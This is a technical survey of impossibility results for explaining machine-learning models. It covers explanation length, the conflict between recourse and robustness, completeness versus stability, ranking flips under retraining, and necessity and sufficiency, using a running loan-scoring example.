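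- Rao concludes that explaining functions of limited steepness takes a length that grows exponentially with the number of features. The proof divides the inputs into a grid and stores a value for every cell. For a steepness of 1 and an error of 0.1, that takes 64 cells with two features and about 3.5 × 10³³ with 24. But this is a length that always suffices, and many functions need far less. Rao's lower bound can't hold for every such function, since a constant function has a very short exact explanation. Even taken at face value, it makes the required length grow only in proportion to the number of features.
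- For a random yes-or-no function of n bits, Rao states that any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of 2ⁿ answers is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. The proof works only up to about 18% of the table's length. An explanation nearly as long as the table could simply list almost all the answers. Trained models aren't random functions in any case.
- Rao argues that local explanations can be much shorter than global ones. In a small enough neighbourhood, the explanation in the proof is the constant f(x₀), which is the trivial "your score is 5" again. For larger neighbourhoods, the proof divides the region into parts but doesn't count the bits needed to store their values.

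Rao also presents a regulatory impossibility theorem, which states that no framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible error. If negligible meant exactly zero, the impossibility would follow for any model whose shortest program is too long for people to understand. For small but non-zero errors, whether it holds depends on the model.

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove that a complex task, a model that performs well, an explanation that people can interpret and complete faithfulness can't all occur together. They call this a quadrilemma. They count an explanation as completely faithful only if a fixed program can calculate the model's output probabilities from it, to any precision. They represent interpretability by shortness, since nobody can understand a text too long to read.

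For an input x, an output y and an explanation of ℓ bits, their inequality is

−log Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2·log(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Here Q(y|x) is the probability the model gives to y, and C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. The constant c doesn't depend on the model, the input or the output. The explanation supplies the model's probabilities, which can be used to compress y into a code of about −log Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces y from x, so their combined length can't be much less than C(y|x). Averaging over real inputs and outputs gives the quadrilemma. If the correct outputs are complex and the model gives them high probability, the explanation must be long.

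The minimum length of an explanation depends on the output. A program can always just print y, so C(y|x) is never much greater than the length of y, and the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the output. For a chatbot's 2,000-character answer, the minimum is at most about 2,000 characters, which is short enough to read. A large image may take millions of bits, so the minimum could be prohibitively long. For a loan decision, y is a single bit, and the inequality requires almost nothing.

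Suzuki and Wang apply the same bound to explanations of a whole model. They point out that a model's weights explain it with complete faithfulness but are unreadable. A small model with 7 billion weights takes up 56 billion bits at 8 bits each, and a person reading day and night can read about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the weights would take 14 years. This explanation is too long, but the theorem doesn't rule out a much shorter one. They also concede that the complexity of a real task is practically impossible to calculate, and that their claim that no short program could perform such tasks well is a hypothesis.

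Feature attributions describe only part of a model's behaviour, and neither paper sets limits on explanations of that kind. Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts of the behaviour that matter for the application. They leave limits on partly faithful explanations to future work.

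## Conflicts between stability, completeness and recourse

The theorems of Bilodeau, Günther and their colleagues limit what someone can learn about a model they can't see. Some conflicts remain even when the attribution method has full access to a single model. One is between stability, in the sense of giving similar people similar explanations, and recourse, which means telling each person what to change. Another is between completeness and a different kind of stability.

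### Recourse and robustness

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, require two properties of an attribution method. They call a method robust if its attributions are continuous, meaning they don't jump when the input changes slightly. Some papers also limit how fast attributions may change, but this stricter condition implies continuity, so an impossibility proof for continuity covers it too.

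Their other property, recourse sensitivity, treats the attribution as a direction to move in. A user at x can reach inputs up to a distance δ away, perhaps with further restrictions such as a fixed age. Some reachable input y may give an outcome that satisfies the user. If so, the attribution must point towards one:

φ(x) = α(y − x), for some α > 0

This requirement is lenient because the attribution can point in any direction that works, its length doesn't matter, and it can take any value if no change within reach would help.

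Robustness and recourse sensitivity are each easy to satisfy alone. A method that gives every input the same attribution is robust, and a method that points to the nearest input with the desired outcome is recourse sensitive.

The paper's running example comes from van Erven's failed attempts to submit a photo for a Dutch railway card. Suppose a website accepts a photo only if the person is clearly lighter or darker than the background. Let x be the person's brightness minus the background's. Suppose also that the site accepts a photo when |x| is at least 1, and that the user can change x by at most 1.2.

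| Current x | Distance to −1 (darken) | Distance to 1 (lighten) | What works |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Darken only |
| −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | Either |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | Either |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Lighten only |

The attribution has to be negative at −0.5 and positive at 0.5, so if it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. It can't be zero where only one direction works, so the zero must lie between −0.2 and 0.2, where both directions work. A zero attribution doesn't indicate a direction, so a user at that point gets no guidance even though moving either way would succeed.

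### When the conflict arises

The general theorem states that for any δ above zero, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both robust and recourse sensitive. It has three conditions:

1. Whether a change satisfies the user depends only on the model's outputs before and after it.
2. Some output z₁ is unsatisfactory, but moving from it to another output z₂ would be enough.
3. The input space contains a straight line longer than δ, along which the user is free to move.

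The result holds whether users can change every feature, change at most k features, or move only in certain directions. The proof uses a scaled version of the photo example, in which the output is z₁ in the middle of the line and z₂ towards both ends. The published function fits only on a line at least 1.75δ long, which is longer than condition 3 guarantees. A function with narrower successful ends fits on any line longer than δ.

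The theorem shows that for every δ, there is a model for which the conflict arises. For a given model, the conflict may arise only at some values of δ. In the photo example, if users can change x by less than 1, nobody near zero can succeed, and the attribution can safely pass through zero there. If they can change it by 2 or more, "darken" works for everyone. The conflict therefore exists only when δ is at least 1 and below 2. Fokkema and colleagues find the same range for a model with two features that accepts every point outside a circle of radius 1.

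The conflict is more likely when users can change only one feature at a time. Fokkema and colleagues show that, in this case, a robust and recourse-sensitive method exists if and only if we can give everyone advice that works for them so that groups with different advice don't touch in feature space.

The lender's model, x₁ + x₁·x₂², fails this test if each applicant can lower either late payments or debt by up to 0.25. For the refused applicant at (1, 2), lowering late payments by 0.25 brings the score to 3.75, below the cutoff of 4, but lowering debt by the same amount leaves it at 4.06. For the refused applicant at (3, 0.7), only lowering debt works. It brings the score to 3.61, while lowering late payments leaves it at 4.10. A continuous path of refused applicants connects these two, and every applicant on it has at least one change that works. Somewhere along the path, the advice has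 to switch abruptly from late payments to debt, because no applicant can change both.

### How existing methods fail

SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are continuous on the smooth models in the paper's examples, so they fail recourse sensitivity. For f(x) = x², SmoothGrad gives 2x, which is zero at x = 0, even though a user there could raise the output by moving in either direction.

Integrated Gradients does worse on f(x) = e^(−x²) when the user wants to lower the output. With a baseline of 0, the attribution is e^(−x²) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at zero. Users who treat its sign as the direction to move would therefore go left, but moving from 2 to 1 raises the output from 0.02 to 0.37. Much of this failure comes from treating the sign as a direction. Dividing the attribution by x gives the average slope from the baseline, and moving against that slope is correct everywhere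 except at 0.

Fokkema and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP and other methods on 53 greyscale profile pictures. Their model measured the squared difference in average brightness between the person and the background. For one rejected picture, each method gave every pixel the same value. The value was large and positive for LIME with hand-drawn segments, slightly negative for SHAP, and zero for the others. Changing every pixel by the same amount doesn't affect the contrast, so none of the methods showed how to get the picture accepted. The example shows that this failure can occur, but not how often it does with real models.

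Counterfactual explanations, by contrast, always provide recourse when it exists, but they can change abruptly when the input changes slightly. In the photo example, the nearest accepted photo is at −1 for a user at −0.01 and at 1 for a user at 0.01.

### Ways around the conflict

Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should usually take priority when an explanation is meant to give advice. They also suggest several ways to keep some stability.

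One approach is to list all the directions that work instead of choosing one. In the photo example, the list would be "darken" below −0.2, "darken or lighten" between −0.2 and 0.2, and "lighten" above 0.2. The list still changes suddenly at −0.2 and 0.2, so it isn't continuous in the strictest sense, but close neighbours always share at least one option.

Another option is to explain the decision through a more abstract feature. The advice "increase the contrast" is correct for every rejected photo and never reverses, but the user at zero still has to choose how to increase it.

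Restricting the model also helps. If the accepted region is convex, meaning that every point on the straight line between two accepted inputs is also accepted, each person has a single nearest accepted input. That input changes continuously with the person's own input, so the counterfactual is both robust and recourse sensitive. A linear model with a cutoff satisfies this condition, but the lender's model doesn't. It approves applicants at (0.7, 2) and (3, 0.5), who score 3.5 and 3.75, but refuses the one halfway between them, who scores 4.74.

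Finally, one could accept the jumps because they are rare. For a simple accept-or-reject model, the inputs with more than one nearest accepted input have zero total volume. Fokkema and colleagues warn against relying on this, because everyone near such an input has a close neighbour who gets very different advice.

### Are attributions meant as advice?

SHAP's defenders can again reply that it was designed to compare a prediction with a baseline, not to give advice, but this doesn't help when an organisation presents SHAP values to people who want to change a decision.

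Reinterpreting the attributions can get around the theorem only if the rule for turning them into advice is discontinuous. A continuous rule produces another continuous attribution, which the theorem also covers. In the photo example, the attribution φ(x) = x works if the user darkens the photo when φ(x) is negative and lightens it otherwise. This attribution is stable, but the advice still reverses at zero.

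The same example shows a weakness in the theorem. The attribution φ(x) = x gives correct advice to everyone except a user at exactly 0, and a failure at one point would hardly matter in practice. The problem becomes larger if users ignore small attributions. Suppose they ignore anything between −1 and 1, and the attribution can change by at most 10 per unit of x. Going from −1 to 1 then takes an interval of x at least 0.2 wide, and everyone inside that interval ignores their attribution.

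Even correct recourse advice can have bad effects. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, note that if many applicants follow their recommendations and the lender refits its model, the decision boundary may move and invalidate the advice. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2024), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, find many plausible scenarios in which providing recourse harms the population as a whole. These findings weaken the assumption that an explanation should always provide recourse, though they don't affect the impossibility theorem itself.

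### Completeness and weak dependence

The other conflict is between completeness and stability. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) studies piecewise linear models, which include neural networks built from units of the form max(0, z). Such a model divides the inputs into regions and applies a linear formula, w·x + b, in each. An attribution method has weak dependence on the input if its attributions are constant within a region and depend only on that region's w and b. The gradient has this property because it equals w throughout the region.

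The sum property conflicts with weak dependence. If the attributions are constant in a region, so is their sum, but the prediction varies within the region unless w is zero. This happens even in a linear model such as 3x₁ + 2x₂, where the gradient is the same at every input but complete attributions change with the input.

Srinivas and Fleuret use a broader definition of completeness, which requires only that we can calculate the prediction from the attributions and the input. We can call this recoverability. The version with a baseline requires that we can calculate the difference between the predictions for the input and the baseline from both of them and their attributions. The sum property implies this version, since the attributions add up to the difference. Under recoverability, a linear model without a constant term no longer causes a conflict, because multiplying the weights by the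 inputs and adding the products gives the prediction.

In general the constant b gets in the way:

1. Weak dependence means that the d attributions in a region are calculated from d + 1 numbers, the weights in w and the constant b.
2. Two different formulas must therefore share the same attributions. The gradient, for example, is 2 for both 2x + 1 and 2x + 3.
3. The same attributions and the same input can lead to only one recovered prediction. The two formulas would have to agree everywhere in the region, which would make them identical.

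The baseline version leads to the same contradiction, except in special cases. If the input and the baseline are in the same region, the constants cancel. If the network has no constant terms, multiplying the gradient by the input recovers the prediction exactly.

Step 2 relies on an unstated assumption that the attributions vary continuously with w and b. Without this assumption, a single number could encode both w and b by alternating their digits, so that 0.12 and 0.34 became 0.1324. Nobody would offer such a number as an explanation, so the omission matters little in practice.

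To show the trade-off in requiring completeness, Srinivas and Fleuret use a model that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The top feature changes even though the same formula, 3x₁ + x₂, applies at all three points.

Their model drops to zero when only one feature is above 1, but the result doesn't depend on that jump. A continuous sum of two one-feature functions, with slopes of 1 then 3 for x₁ and 3 then 1 for x₂, gives the same attributions, and its Shapley values are identical. They call the results counter-intuitive. A defender could reply that most of the score at (1.5, 1.5) built up where x₂ counted for more. This is true, and it is relevant if the question is how the score built up from zero.

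### Giving credit to the constants

Srinivas and Fleuret's solution is to attribute part of the prediction to the network's constants, which engineers call biases. For a network built from max(0, z) units, the prediction splits exactly:

f(x) = Σ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ

The full-gradient representation consists of the input slopes and the bias terms bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ. This longer list is stable because its entries are constant within a region, and complete because together they recover the prediction.

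For example, a network can compute the model min(x, 1), whose slope is zero at x = 2, as 1 − max(1 − x, 0). At x = 2, the input and the inner constant each contribute 0 and the outer constant contributes 1, for a total of 1. At x = 0.5, the input contributes 0.5, the outer constant 1 and the inner constant −1.

These bias scores depend on how the network is written. The same function can be computed as x − max(x − 1, 0), whose only constant gets a score of 0 at x = 0.5. Full gradients therefore fail implementation invariance. They are also of little use to a loan applicant, who can't change a constant inside a network.

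For images, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the scores into a single map called FullGrad. It did best in their two main tests, in which they removed pixels and measured the effect on the output or on a retrained classifier. But they acknowledge that the map can't satisfy both properties either, because it has only one score per pixel.

### Should explanations be continuous?

Robustness and weak dependence are both kinds of stability, but requiring both is too restrictive. Weak dependence keeps attributions constant within each region, and robustness prevents them from jumping at the borders. If the regions and their borders fill the whole input space, a method with both properties has to give every input the same attributions.

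A model that itself jumps causes further trouble. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, prove that no explanation can be stable at a point where the model is discontinuous if it is also locally faithful. They define local faithfulness as

distance between E(x) and E(x′) ≥ c · |f(x) − f(x′)|

for some c > 0 and every x′ near x, where E is the explanation. The proof is short: if arbitrarily small changes in the input can move the output by at least η, the explanation must move by at least cη.

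The result depends mainly on this assumption, which excludes some good explanations. The weights of a linear model describe it perfectly, but they stay the same while the output changes, so they aren't locally faithful. Complete methods with a fixed baseline do satisfy the assumption, because their attributions sum to the prediction minus a constant. When the prediction changes, the absolute changes in the attributions must therefore add up to at least the size of that change.

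This matters if the lender explains its decision instead of its score. If it codes a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, and uses an approved applicant as the baseline, complete attributions sum to 0 for an applicant who scores 3.99 and to 1 for a similar applicant who scores 4.01. That jump accurately reflects the decision. Explaining the score avoids the jump because the score changes gradually. Sengupta and colleagues suggest smoothing the model or measuring stability only away from the model's jumps.

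The advice in the photo example jumps for another reason. The website rejects photos at both −0.01 and 0.01, but the nearest accepted photo changes because there are accepted photos on both sides. Both users get advice that works, and each could follow the other's, so it's hard to see how the jump is unfair to either. The jump would be more of a nuisance to a single user whose measured brightness varied slightly between attempts, because the website might keep reversing its advice.

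A useless explanation can also easily be stable. In one of Sengupta and colleagues' comparisons, an explanation that never changed got a perfect stability score of 1, but its top features had no predictive value (R² of about 0). Gradient times input scored 0.21 for stability over time, yet its top features gave an R² of 0.87.

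## Why no full ranking survives retraining with correlated features

When a lender retrains its model, the most important feature may change even if the attribution method stays the same. When two features carry much the same information, a model can predict about equally well by relying mainly on either one. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no single ranking of the features can match all the models that retraining could produce.

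### Three demands on a ranking

The theorem applies to any measure of importance. In most of their experiments, it is a feature's average absolute SHAP value over many people. Caraker and colleagues want a ranking to be:

1. Faithful: whenever a model gives feature j more importance than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
2. Stable: the ranking is the same for every model in the class, for instance every model that retraining might produce.
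3. Total: the ranking orders every pair of features, without ties.

They call a total ranking "complete", which has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the prediction.

The only premise is that the class of models has the Rashomon property, meaning that for any two correlated features, the class contains models that rank them in opposite orders.

Suppose late payments (x₁) and debt (x₂), both rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, have a correlation of 0.9. One training run gives the lender the score 3x₁ + 2x₂, and another gives 2x₁ + 3x₂. The two scores have a correlation of 0.996, so it is hard to tell from the data which model is better, even though late payments matter more in the first and debt matters more in the second.

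The proof takes four steps:

1. Take two correlated features, j and k. By the Rashomon property, some model f gives j more importance, and another model f′ gives k more.
2. Suppose a ranking meets all three demands. It is total, so it puts one of the features above the other, say j above k.
3. It is stable, so it also puts j above k for f′.
4. To be faithful to f′, it must put k above j, which is a contradiction. If the ranking had put k above j in step 2, f would have produced the same contradiction.

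The impossibility holds even without requiring a total ranking. Under the paper's definition, faithfulness to f requires ranking j strictly above k, and faithfulness to f′ requires the reverse. A tie satisfies neither requirement, so no stable ranking can be faithful to both models, with or without ties. Allowing ties helps only under a weaker definition of faithfulness, where a ranking may leave a pair undecided but never reverses a model's order. Caraker and colleagues need this weaker definition when they recommend ties.

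A similar problem arises with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a feature's attribution is positive. If the answer differs between two models, no fixed answer is faithful to both, and unlike in a ranking, we can't report a tie.

Caraker and colleagues also misdescribe an earlier theorem. They say Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness (in the sum sense) and linearity can't coexist. But Integrated Gradients and the common version of SHAP have both properties, which is why the theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* applies to them.

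### When models disagree about the order

The proof is short because its premise, the Rashomon property, already contains most of the conclusion. A class that includes bad models can easily have this property, so the theorem matters only when the models that disagree are about equally accurate.

Caraker and colleagues show that equally accurate models can rank two features in opposite orders when the features play interchangeable roles in the data. Swapping the two features inside a trained model gives a new model that is just as accurate on the population, but with the two importances reversed. If training is random and treats the features alike, each order occurs half the time.

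Models can rank features differently even when the features are independent. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) simulated 10,000 credit scores from four independent features and trained five kinds of model on them. In the true formula, credit utilization is slightly more important than delinquencies (25 versus 24). Three of the models kept that order, but the support vector machine and one of the neural networks reversed it.

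Correlation makes the swaps larger. In a linear regression on two standardised features, the variance of the difference between their estimated weights is

2σ² / [n(1 − ρ)]

where σ² is the noise variance, n is the number of rows and ρ is the correlation. This is ten times as large at a correlation of 0.9 as at zero, and a hundred times as large at 0.99. Uncorrelated features of equal importance can also swap places, but with plenty of data the gap between them is too small to matter.

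Correlated features can also have a stable order if one is clearly more important. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, applicants' age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much and the order never became unstable. It is unclear how big the difference must be. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the features' true effects, the order flipped 48% of the time in one of the paper's experiments and never in another.

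### What the computer checked

Caraker and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The checked proof of the ranking theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. Results about particular kinds of model need further assumptions about training, which the project has reduced from 16 axioms to six. One is that any feature can be dominant in some model, and another is that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the model's trees split on it. Lean does not check whether real training software satisfies these axioms.

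| Model | Importance of the dominant feature relative to its correlated partner | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 1/(1 − ρ²) | Proved in Lean from the axioms |
| Lasso | Infinite | Proved in Lean, assuming the Lasso keeps only one of the features |
| Random forest | Approaches 1 as the number of trees grows | Argued on paper, not tested |

Boosting builds trees in sequence, with each tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. When two features are correlated, whichever happens to be chosen first accounts for the information they share, which leaves less for the other to explain. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts a split-count ratio of 5.3. The measured ratios were much lower, at 2.0 for trees with a single split, 1.3 for trees of depth three and 2.5 for trees of depth ten.

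Caraker and colleagues' assumption about the Lasso is too strong. They apply it at any correlation above zero, but with enough data the Lasso gives equal weights to two equally useful features that are not perfectly correlated. It often drops one when data are scarce or the correlation is very high.

A random forest trains its trees independently, so no feature keeps an early advantage, and two interchangeable features end up with similar importances. Their order can still flip when the forest is retrained, but the flip matters less because the ratio of their importances is near 1.

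### How often rankings flip

The flip rate measures how often retrained models rank two features in opposite orders. For interchangeable features it is 50%, the rate expected by chance.

On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models and got 24 different top-three rankings. Two measures of cell nucleus size, worst perimeter and worst area, had a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48%. Part of the instability came from giving each model a different split of the data. When all models used the same training and test data, the share of feature pairs with a flip rate above 10% fell from 37% to 23%.

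Neural networks were less stable, with 87% of pairs above that threshold. Sampling noise in SHAP explains little of this, because with one network fixed and only the background sample redrawn, 11% of pairs were unstable.

A survey of 77 public datasets measured how common the problem is. For each dataset, 20 boosted-tree models were trained with different random seeds. A dataset counted as unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%, meaning at least 3 of the 20 models disagreed with the rest on how to rank the two. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

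Twenty models are too few to measure a flip rate precisely. If one order of a pair of features has a true probability of 10%, the survey has only a 32% chance of flagging that pair. Caraker and colleagues conclude that 68% is a conservative lower bound and that the true figure is probably 75–85%.

That doesn't follow, because a dataset needs only one unstable pair to count as unstable. A pair with a true rate of 5% still has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold by luck. If a dataset had 20 such pairs and they were independent, it would count as unstable 79% of the time. This probably explains part of the jump among datasets with more features. The survey also counts swaps between features that hardly matter, so the 68% doesn't show how often the top of a ranking changes.

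These figures are for whole-model rankings. Rankings for individual people can be more stable on average, contrary to what Caraker and colleagues argue. With the lender's two models and the average person as the baseline, an applicant at (2, 0.5) gets attributions of (6, 1) from one model and (4, 1.5) from the other, so late payments come first in both. The order flips only for people whose two values are similar in size. Individual rankings can still be unstable. On a German credit dataset, 45% of applicants got different top features from models that were about equally good.

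### Ways out

The simplest way to avoid the impossibility is to give up stability and accept a different ranking for each model. Anyone who runs SHAP on a single model already does this. The ranking is faithful to that model but may change when the lender retrains it.

Another option is to allow ties. One method in the paper's comparison ranked two features only if their confidence intervals didn't overlap. At a correlation of 0.9, its flip rate was 3.1%, compared with 18.7% for single models, but it left nearly half of the correlated pairs unranked.

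Caraker and colleagues prefer DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), which trains many models independently and averages their absolute SHAP values. With 25 models, the flip rate in the same comparison was 3.7%. Resampling the data used to compute SHAP for a single model made no difference, because the disagreement is between models.

*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), the companion paper, reports that training the models independently is enough to remove most of the bias in linear problems with highly correlated features. Independent training was also the most effective remedy tested on nonlinear problems.

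However, averaging alone doesn't produce ties. Even after 25 models, one of two interchangeable features will have a slightly higher average, and either is equally likely to be ahead. The proof that DASH gives them equal scores assumes a balanced set of models, in which each feature dominates equally often. In practice, DASH needs a rule for declaring a tie, and the paper suggests declaring one when the average scores differ by less than 1.96 standard errors.

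Ranking nearly interchangeable features consistently may require averaging over many models. For the two measurements of cell nuclei, the flip rate was 45% with one model, 30% with averages of 25, and zero with averages of 50. The zero is probably an artefact, because there were only 50 models to draw from, so every average of 50 was the same. By the paper's formula, reducing the flip rate to 5% would take about 120 models.

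Switching to the conditional rule for removing features can make the swaps smaller, but it doesn't prevent them either. If the features are normally distributed, an applicant at (1, 1) gets marginal Shapley values of (3, 2) from the lender's first model and (2, 3) from its second. The conditional values are (2.55, 2.45) and (2.45, 2.55). The order still flips, but the gap between the two features is a tenth as large. Caraker and colleagues prove that flips remain possible when the features have equal effects and symmetric causal roles. Their experiment used a version of the marginal rule, so it doesn't test the conditional rule.

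### Does an explanation have to match models nobody uses?

The main objection to the theorem is that a refused applicant faces only one model. If the lender's score is 3x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ is late payments and x₂ is debt, reducing late payments by one unit lowers the score by 3, and reducing debt by one unit lowers it by 2. Another training run might have swapped the coefficients, but that model didn't make the decision. Calling the features tied would hide a real difference from the applicant.

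Caraker and colleagues accept much of this. They note that a fixed training procedure with a fixed seed gives a reproducible ranking, and they recommend giving people who are debugging a deployed model that model's own SHAP values, with a warning.

If two auditors examine models trained with different random seeds and reach opposite conclusions about hidden discrimination, both may be right about the model they examined, because changing the seed can change how much a model relies on a feature. So the claim that the audit depends on the seed and not on the model's actual reliance on the feature goes too far.

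The theorem matters more when people treat a ranking as a fact about the data. A researcher who reports that the perimeter of cell nuclei matters more than their area for diagnosing breast cancer is making a claim about the disease, and a ranking that reverses with the random seed is poor evidence for that claim. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that even a perfectly accurate model with a perfectly faithful explanation can differ in structure from the phenomenon it predicts. A ranking meant to describe the data should therefore at least stay the same when the model is retrained.

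Surviving isn't enough, because a training procedure that always favoured whichever column came first would give a stable ranking that was still arbitrary.

Which standard applies depends on what the ranking is supposed to describe. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues more generally that an explanation's purpose and use must determine what it claims, because its form doesn't. The lender can meet both standards by deploying the average of its models. Because SHAP is additive, an applicant's signed SHAP values, averaged across the models, are then exactly the SHAP values of the deployed model. For the two models above, the deployed model is 2.5x₁ + 2.5x₂, so the tie between late payments and debt is a real property of the model that makes the decision.

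## Necessary and sufficient features as a link between attributions and counterfactuals

Late payments and debt can also tie in the lender's original model if the applicant asks about the refusal instead of the score. This applicant cares less about how the 5 points divide between the two features than about the score reaching 4 and which changes would have kept it below 4.

A counterfactual explanation answers that question directly, for example "You would have been approved with a debt of 1.7." Two ideas from logic, necessity and sufficiency, connect such explanations to feature attribution. A feature is necessary if changing it, with the others held fixed, can alter the decision. A set of features is sufficient if keeping them at the person's values guarantees the same decision whatever values the other features take.

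Suppose each feature can take only the applicant's own value or zero:

| Features kept at the applicant's value | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments and debt | 5 | Refuse |
| Late payments only | 1 | Approve |
| Debt only | 0 | Approve |
| Neither | 0 | Approve |

Setting either feature to zero leads to approval, so each is necessary for the refusal. Together they are sufficient, though neither is alone. The two features therefore play the same role in the refusal, but Shapley values rank late payments (3) above debt (2), while Integrated Gradients ranks debt (8/3) above late payments (7/3). Both methods divide the model's score. If we instead code a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, each feature has a Shapley value of ½.

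In most real models, no small set of features guarantees the decision, so researchers replace the logical definitions with probabilistic ones. The sufficiency of a set is then the probability that the decision stays the same when we fix the values of the features in the set and vary the rest. Its necessity is the probability that the decision changes when we vary the features in the set and fix the rest.

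### Testing attributions with counterfactuals

In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) derive both kinds of explanation from Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality, which deals with the causes of particular events. Their example is a model with three binary features that outputs 1 if 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5. When all three features are 1, the total is 0.6. Setting x₁ alone to 0 changes the output, so x₁ is a "but-for" cause. Setting x₂ alone to 0 doesn't, but x₂ still counts as an actual cause because changing it would change the output if x₃ were 0. No single feature is sufficient for an output of 1, since even x₁ adds only 0.4.

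Mothilal and colleagues then define two scores over a set of possible situations. The first, α, is the share in which a feature value causes the output, and the second, β, is the share in which setting the feature to that value produces the output. Counterfactual methods look for features with high α. They argue that LIME and SHAP are closer to β. The link is fairly direct for LIME, because when the output is yes-or-no, a regression coefficient estimates how much more often the output occurs with the feature value than without it.

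To estimate the scores, they use software that generates counterfactuals:

- For necessity, the software may change only the feature being tested. The score is the share of requested counterfactuals that it finds.
- For sufficiency, the software may change everything except that feature. The score is the success rate with all features free minus the success rate with this one fixed.

They ran this on 200 test inputs from each of three datasets: Adult-Income (eight features), LendingClub (eight) and German-Credit (20). On German-Credit, none of the top three features from LIME or SHAP had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Sufficiency was near zero on Adult-Income and German-Credit. LendingClub has one dominant feature, a loan grade the company assigns, and changing it alone was almost always enough to get one counterfactual. Even the loan grade's sufficiency was mostly below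 20%.

These numbers make the attributions look worse than they are. The software had to find up to eight different counterfactuals, but a yes-or-no feature has only one other value and so can yield at most one. Its necessity therefore can't exceed 25% when four are required. Mothilal and colleagues also compared single top features with all the lower-ranked features together (17 of them on German-Credit). Within the top three, higher-ranked features usually had higher necessity.

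The low sufficiency scores are also hard to reconcile with the claim that LIME and SHAP measure sufficiency. A feature can add a lot to a prediction on average without guaranteeing that prediction.

Features can also be ranked by how often they change across the counterfactuals for an input. On German-Credit, the correlation between this measure and LIME or SHAP was below 0.25 when the counterfactuals came from DiCE, which looks for varied ones. The features that LIME ranked 13th and 18th were DiCE's top two for 98% of the inputs. In a hospital model with over 200 features, DiCE gave the most importance to triage measurements, LIME to the patient's main complaint, and SHAP to demographic features.

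### A common probability

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, build a more general framework. The user supplies a model with a yes-or-no output, and then makes three choices:

1. The context, which is a distribution of inputs to compare.
2. The candidate factors, such as "has the applicant's debt" or "has both the applicant's debt and late payments".
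3. An order of preference among the factors, for instance shorter before longer.

For a factor c and a decision y, they define

probability of sufficiency = P(decision is y | c holds)

probability of necessity = P(c holds | decision is y)

Sufficiency is the precision, and necessity the recall, of a rule that predicts y whenever c holds. If the four cases in the lender's table are equally likely, keeping late payments alone has a sufficiency of ½ and a necessity of 1, and so does keeping debt alone. Keeping both features gives a sufficiency and necessity of 1.

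Changing the context can break the tie. Suppose 30% of the lender's customers match the applicant on both features, 10% have the late payments without the debt, 30% have the debt without the late payments, and 30% have neither. The sufficiency of late payments is then 0.3/0.4 = 75%, and that of debt is 0.3/0.6 = 50%, although the model hasn't changed.

This probability of necessity also differs from the chance that a change would reverse the decision. If a lender refuses 100 applicants and 90 of them have large debts, the necessity of large debt for refusal is 90%. If the other 10 are among 1,000 applicants without large debts, the approval rate in that group is 99%. Watson and colleagues can express this approval rate too, as the sufficiency of not having large debts for approval. Other papers use different definitions. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) measures how often removing the selected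 parts of a time series changes the prediction, counting only cases where those parts alone preserve it.

Their algorithm looks for minimal factors. A factor is minimal if it reaches a sufficiency threshold τ and no factor preferred to it does. With the four equally likely cases and τ = 0.9, the pair of late payments and debt is the only minimal factor for the refusal. With τ = 0.4, late payments and debt each qualify alone, and the pair is excluded because it is longer than necessary.

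Three familiar methods then become special cases:

- SHAP's value function is a probability of sufficiency if the model's output is 0 or 1. The expected output when only some features are known is the probability of a 1 given those features. A Shapley value is therefore a feature's average increase in sufficiency.
- An anchor's precision is the sufficiency of its rule.
- A counterfactual is the cheapest change that is sufficient for the opposite decision.

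This link unifies the ingredients of the methods more than the methods themselves. It doesn't explain why an attribution should average over all feature orders, as the Shapley value does, and it doesn't cover gradients. It also needs a yes-or-no output, so it can't determine how to divide the applicant's 5 points. Watson and colleagues defend that restriction by arguing that a borrower probably cares less about the exact credit score than about why it is below some cutoff, such as 700.

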